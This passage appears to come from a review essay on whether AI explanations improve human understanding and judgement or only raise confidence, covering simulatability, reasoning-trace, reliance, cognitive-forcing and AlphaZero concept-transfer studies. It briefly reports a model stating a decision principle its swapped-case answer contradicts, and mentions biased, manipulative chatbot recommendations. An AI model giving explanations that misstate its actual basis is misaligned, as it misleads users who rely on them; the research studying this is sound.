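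The order of the test is also a problem, as it was in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, and seeing the questions again might by itself improve a few answers and make people more confident. The rise in confidence is too large to attribute to chance in the same way, but some of it could come from this familiarity.

Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both human participants and AI models doing the same task. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which accuracy barely changed or fell on the three kinds of question that language models wrote. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, calling the human gains "modest and uneven" and acknowledging that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

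On the "if" questions, people did worse than chance, with or without explanations. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins. The model answered no. Its explanation was that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if someone altered them to match a pin's size, shape and weight. This change removes one of the model's reasons but leaves the others, and the explanation doesn't show which reason mattered most.

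Participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a principle that also applied to the follow-up question. Explanations helped little when the follow-up was so similar to the original question that participants had already guessed correctly. In some cases, a plausible detail led participants away from a correct prediction. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

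### What AI readers learn from explanations

Mayne and colleagues used a much larger counterfactual test to find out whether explanations contain information about a model's future answers. Their readers were five AI models, not people, so the results show that an AI reader can get this information from explanations, but not that a human user would benefit from it.

They measure the benefit with the normalised simulatability gain. Suppose a predictor is right with probability A₀ without an explanation and A₁ with one. The plain gain is A₁ − A₀. But a predictor that starts at .70 can improve by at most .30, and one that starts at .90 by at most .10, so comparing plain gains would be unfair to explanations of easily predicted models. Dividing the gain by the largest possible improvement gives

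NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from .70 to .79, the result is .09/.30 = .30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's mistakes. A rise from .90 to .93 also gives .30. Explanations score 0 if they make no difference and 1 if they allow perfect prediction. Misleading explanations give a negative score, so a fall from .70 to .64 gives −.20. The measure becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is very high. A fall from .98 to .97 gives −.50, although it may be one extra mistake in 100.

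The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The cases in each pair, such as two patients, differed in one or two respects. A model assessed the first case and explained its answer, and the five predictors then guessed its answer for the second. Mayne and colleagues drew most of the cases from real data because invented changes can produce medically implausible patients.

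Explanations improved predictions of all 18 models tested, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, from starting points of 64% to 75%. Results varied more by subject, with average gains of 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from some small models made predictions worse.

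About 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. These percentages may overstate the harm because they include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanations.

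A convincing explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for an answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The models' own explanations helped slightly more. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five model families, the replacements gave 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues reasonably see the remaining difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

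The gain also varied by predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 points and the three weaker ones by 11 or 12, partly because the stronger ones started with fewer mistakes to correct. Explanations also helped partly by correcting a bias in these particular predictors. All five expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one between 17% and 39% of the time without an explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with one.

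For the Qwen models, whose reasoning traces are public, predictors gained more from explanations written for users than from the full traces, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. The relevant points may have been harder to find in the traces.

### Which sentence led to which

A reasoning trace looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, and it can make people more willing to accept that answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) examines whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones.

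They used a removal test to find out. Take a trace up to some sentence, which they call the target. Delete one earlier sentence, leave everything else as it was, and have the model write the target again. If the new sentence means something different, the deleted one influenced the target. In symbols, M(q, s) is the sentence that model M writes after question q and the earlier sentences s. An earlier sentence c influenced the target if

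M(q, s) ≉ M(q, s without c),

where ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The researchers set the models to choose the likeliest continuation every time, so the only possible cause of a difference was the missing sentence. Another language model judged whether the two versions meant the same thing, and the researchers used only clear cases.

The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems that both models could solve easily. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a trace with a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without the sentence that influenced it.

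Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background, experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions. Participants evidently shared an idea of how the parts of a trace were connected, and it was usually wrong. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

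Two of the questions show why the task was hard for readers. In the first, a model calculated that 16 glasses would cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought this depended on an earlier sentence in which the model calculated the discount. The correct answer was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Ordinary reading would not connect the two remarks, but without the opening words, the model went straight on to state the total.

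In the second question, the target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The most popular choice was "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle", which is obviously relevant, but deleting it changed nothing because the trace repeated the same fact just before the target.

Readers who chose the popular answer had understood the arithmetic. The removal test can miss a fact that a model relies on if the fact appears twice. It can also exaggerate the importance of a remark. If a model is almost equally likely to continue in two ways, deleting a trivial remark may change which one it chooses, and the test counts that as influence, just as it would if an essential number were deleted.

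The experiment is good evidence that people can't find these influences by reading, so they shouldn't treat a trace as a transparent account of how one sentence led to the next. But Levy and colleagues tested influence only on the next sentence, and the deleted words may have had no effect on the final answer. They did not ask anyone to predict that answer, and a reader who doesn't know why a model checked its work could still predict that its answer will be $64.

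### Why people may gain less than AI readers

These findings seem to conflict. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes made by AI readers but, by the same formula, only about 5% (.020/.386) of those made by Hong and Roth's human readers. Levy and colleagues' participants could hardly follow the traces.

Some of the conflict may be due to small samples. Hong and Roth's gain has a rough margin of error of five percentage points either way, which puts the normalised gain between −8% and 18%. The upper part of that range overlaps with the results for AI readers. Mayne and colleagues' average of 6% on moral dilemmas is also about as low as the figure for human readers, so the choice of topic alone could explain the difference.

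The experiments also tested different things. Mayne and colleagues' predictors could check whether an explanation mentioned the feature that had changed, such as a patient's age. Hong and Roth's follow-up questions often required a guess about what the model knew or assumed. Levy and colleagues asked about the model's process, and an explanation can help people predict future answers while describing that process badly. Similarly, a planning committee's published reasons may help a builder predict its next decision even if the members reached their decision in some other way.

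The type of mistake a predictor makes also matters. The AI predictors expected too many changes, and explanations led them to expect fewer. Many of Hong and Roth's participants already assumed that the model would give the same answer to a similar question. An explanation that mainly gives reasons to expect the same answer would help the AI predictors but not these participants, however carefully they read it.

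Even so, explanations probably contain useful information that many human readers don't extract. Baer and colleagues provide the best evidence, because everybody in their top group had the same task and equally correct highlights. The information was enough for 23 people to predict well, but the other 28 did worse with it. A predictor's improvement shows only how much of the information that predictor used. A score of zero can mean that the explanation was empty or that the reader missed what was in it, and the only way to find out is to test the explanation on other readers.

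No experiment described here gave people and AI models the same explanations on equal terms. Hong and Roth came closest, since they tested AI judges as well as people. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the AI judges could say that they couldn't guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. In one comparison, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%, mostly because it attempted 77% of the questions instead of 44%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81% to 85%.

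A fair comparison would give both kinds of reader the same original cases, explanations and follow-up questions, and require an answer to every question. Researchers would randomly choose which cases each person saw with an explanation. They would show nobody the same case twice, so that improvement from a second look could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. The model's answer would change in half of the follow-ups. The researchers would score those separately, to show whether an explanation had improved a reader's understanding or only made them expect more or less change.

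The comparison would also need substitute explanations, such as one by another model that gave the same answer, and a text of similar length with no useful content. Some people should practice with feedback, as Baer and colleagues' participants did, because a person who has never seen a model's explanations may not know what to look for. Confidence ratings would show whether people can tell when an explanation has helped them.

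A study that could detect a small improvement in accuracy would have to be much larger than Hong and Roth's. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from .62 to .67, researchers would need about 1,400 predictions in each condition, even if all the predictions were independent. To detect a rise of two percentage points, they would need about 9,000.

Levy and colleagues' questions would also be worth giving to AI readers. If a capable model also scored about 29%, the influences are probably not visible in the text, and training people to find them would not help. If it scored 70%, the text contains clues that people overlook, which researchers could try to identify and teach.

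## When explanations improve judgement and when they only raise confidence

Most people who use an AI system want to know whether to believe its current answer and don't need to predict its next one. In Haag's meta-analysis, explanations improved people's performance very little on average, but that average may combine cases in which explanations help a great deal with cases in which they only make people more confident. The effect could depend on whether the reader can use the explanation to check the answer, whether they bother to, and how the explanation is laid out.

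### Answers that readers can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is an AI system that says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The task resembles an NP-complete problem, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

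People who can check answers this way can do better than either they or the system would alone. If the system is right with probability p, and a person working alone is right with probability h, then a person who accepts only the right answers and solves the remaining problems unaided will be right with probability

p + (1 − p) × h.

Even a bad system is slightly useful if its mistakes are obvious. In Fok and Weld's example, a system that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

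Most explanations don't make mistakes obvious. Fok and Weld describe a system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects as its explanation. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake, which is the same work as classifying it unaided. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights the words in a reliable article that name Ulm. This may be why Haag found no difference between types of explanation. If Fok and Weld are right, the type matters less than whether a particular explanation lets the reader check a particular answer.

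Even a good check may be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them can't confirm the answer either, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so they could easily have classified a borderline case in the way that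 suited their theory.

### Visual puzzles and law-test questions

Cohen and colleagues tested this more recently in three experiments with university students from scientific and technical fields. The first two used visual puzzles, in which the student works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a heatmap or a short text written by a language model.

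| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. It didn't help them find the AI's mistakes either. On puzzles the AI got wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

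The persuasion view predicts this result, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone saw the explanation last, and nobody took a third look at a puzzle without one, so part of the small rise in confidence could come from having more time. The screen also told students that the AI was about 76% accurate, while the published percentages imply that it was right on only about half of the puzzles they completed, so students started with too high an opinion of it.

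In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answers, six of the ten being correct, and got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Their accuracy did not differ significantly whether they saw the answers alone or with a text, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

The groups differed more in how often they corrected the AI's mistakes. Students who read the language model's text did so in 13 of 80 chances (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those who saw probabilities. A test across the four groups fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = .055). Fluent explanations may have made the AI's mistakes in the puzzles harder to notice, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

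Cohen and colleagues also calculated the score if a simple rule had decided when to use the AI. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its highest probability was well above the second highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, higher than any group, but they calculated this from the answers of the students who saw probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

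The third experiment gave a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
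| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so their improvement can't have come only from a greater willingness to agree with it. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the answer, with about 16 points coming from accepting right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones. Still, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

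Students who read the language model's text gave similar ratings of their understanding on the two tasks, 4.10 out of 5 for the puzzles and 4.40 for the law questions, even though they corrected about three times as many mistakes on the law questions.

The verification argument may explain this. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the written question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture and inspect the panels again. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they changed the model along with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations and sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. The newer ChatGPT-5 explained the law questions, so those explanations may simply have been better. The probabilities were also less useful on the law questions, because the model often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

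The comparison within the law experiment keeps the task the same. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, and Fok and Weld had listed that study's logic questions among the tasks where explanations don't let people check the answer. Students did only modestly better with those explanations than with the answer alone. They did much better on the same questions with a language model's explanations, so whether people can check an answer seems to depend on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task. Each group had only 20 students, so the experiment needs repeating.

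### Sources and contradictions

A reader can check the steps of an argument by thinking them through, but facts are harder to check because a false population figure looks just like a true one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied two things that might help: source links and contradictions within an explanation.

Researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 13 cases its first answer was wrong, and in 9 of those the person ended up agreeing with it. They then had people try the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or challenging the answer. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

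In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The d′ values below measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones and are calculated from the published percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
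|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Two of the values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations mainly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. d′ changed by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. With sources alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and d′ changed by about three standard errors.

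Adding explanations to sources brought back some of the overreliance. People who saw both were right on only 23.1% of the questions Theta got wrong, but rated their confidence in those answers at 5.61 out of 7.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Right and wrong answers had the same number of links, so if links had only made answers look respectable, people should have accepted more of both. Instead, they accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because of the minority who read the pages. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, but careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of that difference. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

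Readers can spot a contradiction within an explanation without consulting other sources. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. So some people noticed, but most still accepted answers they could have refuted from the explanation alone. Only three of the explanations contained contradictions, and they concerned different questions from the rest, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

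More people check the evidence when it is right in front of them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two documents were available in the same window as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. One of the documents showed that this claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The original author had written that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years.

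Everyone in the experiment saw how certain the system was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third read neither. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, works out at about 1.0 in all three groups. But people with explanations read less: 55% and 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Explanations apparently replaced some checking without making people worse at judging the verdicts. Since everyone could see the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have managed without them.

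### Whether readers make the effort

A reader who could check an answer may still not do it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study planned to compare ways of presenting explanations. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

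In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong option. About 87% of participants did not follow it. Across the whole study, participants spent less than five seconds on the final choice in 45% of cases.

Missing the hidden instruction doesn't show that participants weren't trying. It was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. In general, participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's advice, close to the AI's 73%.

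Spending longer on an explanation didn't necessarily improve judgement either. People took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none. Those with no experience of AI who read the text switched to the AI's prediction in 77% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, but also in 73% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they report the percentages without a statistical test. Even so, the result fits the verification argument, because knowing that a student's grades counted heavily in a prediction doesn't let people check whether the student will drop out, however closely they read the explanation.

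An earlier study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tried to make people think harder by using "cognitive forcing". These designs interrupt quick agreement, for example by making people wait for the AI's suggestion or decide for themselves first. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right 75% of the time.

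| Found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with explanation and forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on meals the AI got right, which cancelled out most of the benefit. People seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, but not much better at judging when to doubt it.

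Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. The evidence was mixed. When the AI was wrong, only people high in this trait became significantly better at the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. But people high and low in the trait improved about equally at finding the ingredient to replace.

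Another account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, there is little point in reading it. In a simple version of the idea, a check is worth making when

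q × L > c,

where q is the probability that it will catch a mistake, L is the loss from that mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a mistake would waste 20 minutes and a check would always catch it. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth up to two minutes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, it is worth only 24 seconds. People therefore have good reason to check less as systems improve, although the remaining mistakes may be just as harmful.

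Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies, in which 731 people in all solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because following a drawn route saved a lot of work. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for accuracy. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes. Mazes are an almost ideal task for checking an AI's answers, so the studies show that the account can be right, but not how often ordinary explanations meet its conditions.

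Later findings on forcing are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In another experiment described in the paper, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. This suggests that making an answer easier to check works better than making it harder to reach. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that the designs that reduce overreliance tend to be the ones people find most frustrating or cumbersome. People may therefore not put up with them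 for long.

### How the reasoning is laid out

If effort matters, a better layout should help by making mistakes easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The formats ranged from little more than a direct answer to reasoning that filled in a template from earlier solutions. Fifty people looked for errors the researchers had inserted into some of the reasoning, and later chose the format they liked best.

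| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning that is planned out or divided into smaller problems, although plain steps help them more. People did do badly with the plan format, but they only slightly preferred it, with 13 votes against 11 for plain steps. Dividing the problem into smaller ones was just as popular as plain steps, and people located errors almost as well with it. It led to more false alarms, but the percentages correspond to about five in 24 judgements, compared with two in 26 for plain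 steps, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

The experiment may also have made errors easier to find than usual, because each person saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors in only some of them, and could compare the versions. The comparison between formats was also uneven, since only two had errors inserted into factual problems. The safest conclusion is that people don't reliably find the most errors in the format they like best.

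*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) is a smaller example of layout affecting effort but not understanding. Eighteen graduate students saw the combined reasoning of four language models as a graph, a vote or a debate. They identified the main point and the source of disagreement about equally well in each format, with scores of 82%, 82% and 79%. The graph took the least effort, 0.9 points less than the vote on a five-point scale. The lower effort could be useful if it leaves people with more energy for checking, but the questions were about what the models had argued, not whether the models were right.

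Designers often hope to reduce effort with progressive disclosure, which shows a little at first and more when the user asks. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested this with descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. Their 32 participants read a summary or a detailed version, either all at once or in stages. Detailed versions raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them although they took more mental effort. Revealing the details in stages didn't reliably reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

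It is hard to say whether the participants had learned more. The researchers asked them to describe the system's strengths and weaknesses and judged how accurate these critiques were. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt call this a limited measure of understanding, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed version and skipped others, and warn that participants may have overestimated how much they understood.

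A project page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), presents staged detail as a clear success that produced the best critiques and took no more effort than a summary. The claim about effort conflicts with the published abstract, which is more reliable.

### Judging an answer and knowing the system

Much of the disagreement about whether explanations teach or persuade, at least for single answers, can be explained by whether readers can check the explanation and how much effort that takes. Readers can find mistakes when they have something in front of them to compare the explanation with and a reason to compare it. Otherwise they have to go by how sensible the explanation sounds, and they can become more confident without judging the answer any better. Arguments for and against an answer may also help, because they give readers specific objections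 to check. Layout seems to matter mainly because it can save readers work, though the evidence on this is thin.

The conflicting findings are not fully reconciled, even for single answers. The clearest evidence that easier checking reduces overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. Other experiments changed several things at once or let people decide whether to check. No theory of checking predicts exactly how many people will overlook a contradiction in a short paragraph.

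A larger gap remains because the teaching view is about understanding the system, and people can judge an answer well without that understanding. Someone can check a drawn route to the exit of a maze whether the AI found it by that route, by another method or by luck. Fok and Weld accept this consequence of their argument. They hold that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single isolated decision, but allow that faithful explanations may help people understand a system better over time. The readers in Cohen and colleagues' law-test experiment could have gained all 24 points by following the logic of the questions, without learning anything about where ChatGPT-5 tends to fail. The experiment didn't ask them to predict its answers to new questions.

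A mental model of the system becomes more important when an answer can't be checked. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override the camera before seeing the picture. Fok and Weld call this "strategy-graded" reliance, which means relying on whichever of the person and the system is more likely to be right, given what the person knows beforehand. By this standard, following a system that is right 99.999% of the time is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. But people can only apply the standard if they know when the system is reliable, and they may not learn that from an explanation that lets them check one answer.

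Checking answers could still teach users about the system indirectly. On the third view, people learn what a system can do from its record of right and wrong answers, and each answer a user verifies adds to that record. The record would probably be lopsided, since Spillner and colleagues' participants spent much less time on advice they already agreed with. Users who do the same would learn about mistakes that surprised them but miss the mistakes they share with the system.

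## What users take over from a model's own knowledge

People can pick up a system's mistakes by learning from it. A loan officer who concludes from an explanation that people in new jobs default more often will still believe it after the system is switched off. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes a hypothetical loan officer who learns that a system predicts creditworthiness largely from how people charge their smartphones, and who then starts judging his daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his.

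This kind of learning can help or mislead users, depending on what the model has learned. A model trained on a huge number of cases may have found patterns that no human has noticed, and users could learn them from its explanations. They could just as easily pick up the model's errors. The best case for learning from a model comes from chess.

### New ideas for chess grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any human player by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

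When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the position into a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, written v · z, gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept.

To find v, they used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero builds when it looks ahead. They compared the line of play it chose with worse lines it rejected, assuming that the chosen line had more of some concept. They then looked for the simplest v that fits:

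minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero. As printed, the condition also allows a v of all zeros, so a working version must require some margin. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

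Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

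The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters. A concept can count as novel here even if human players already know each of the ideas it combines.

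In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead, even though the detour seems to waste time. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but doing it to prepare a slow, long-term queen sacrifice is much less familiar.

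The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each player worked on three or four concepts, which nobody named or described to them. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

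| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved, but almost half of the total gain came from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Across the 13 concepts, players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error can't be right, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but much less conclusive.

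The more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the AI student had a comparison condition with random positions. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player may start looking for surprising moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players already look for such moves and so are less susceptible to this effect. The experiment could have settled the question with a second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test.

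Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. It is good evidence that a few experts can learn something from a much stronger model by studying examples of its play, though some ideas did not transfer even to them. One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle about valuing space over material, but in the final round rejected a pawn advance based on the same idea because Black could hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would bring the method closer to agentic interpretability.

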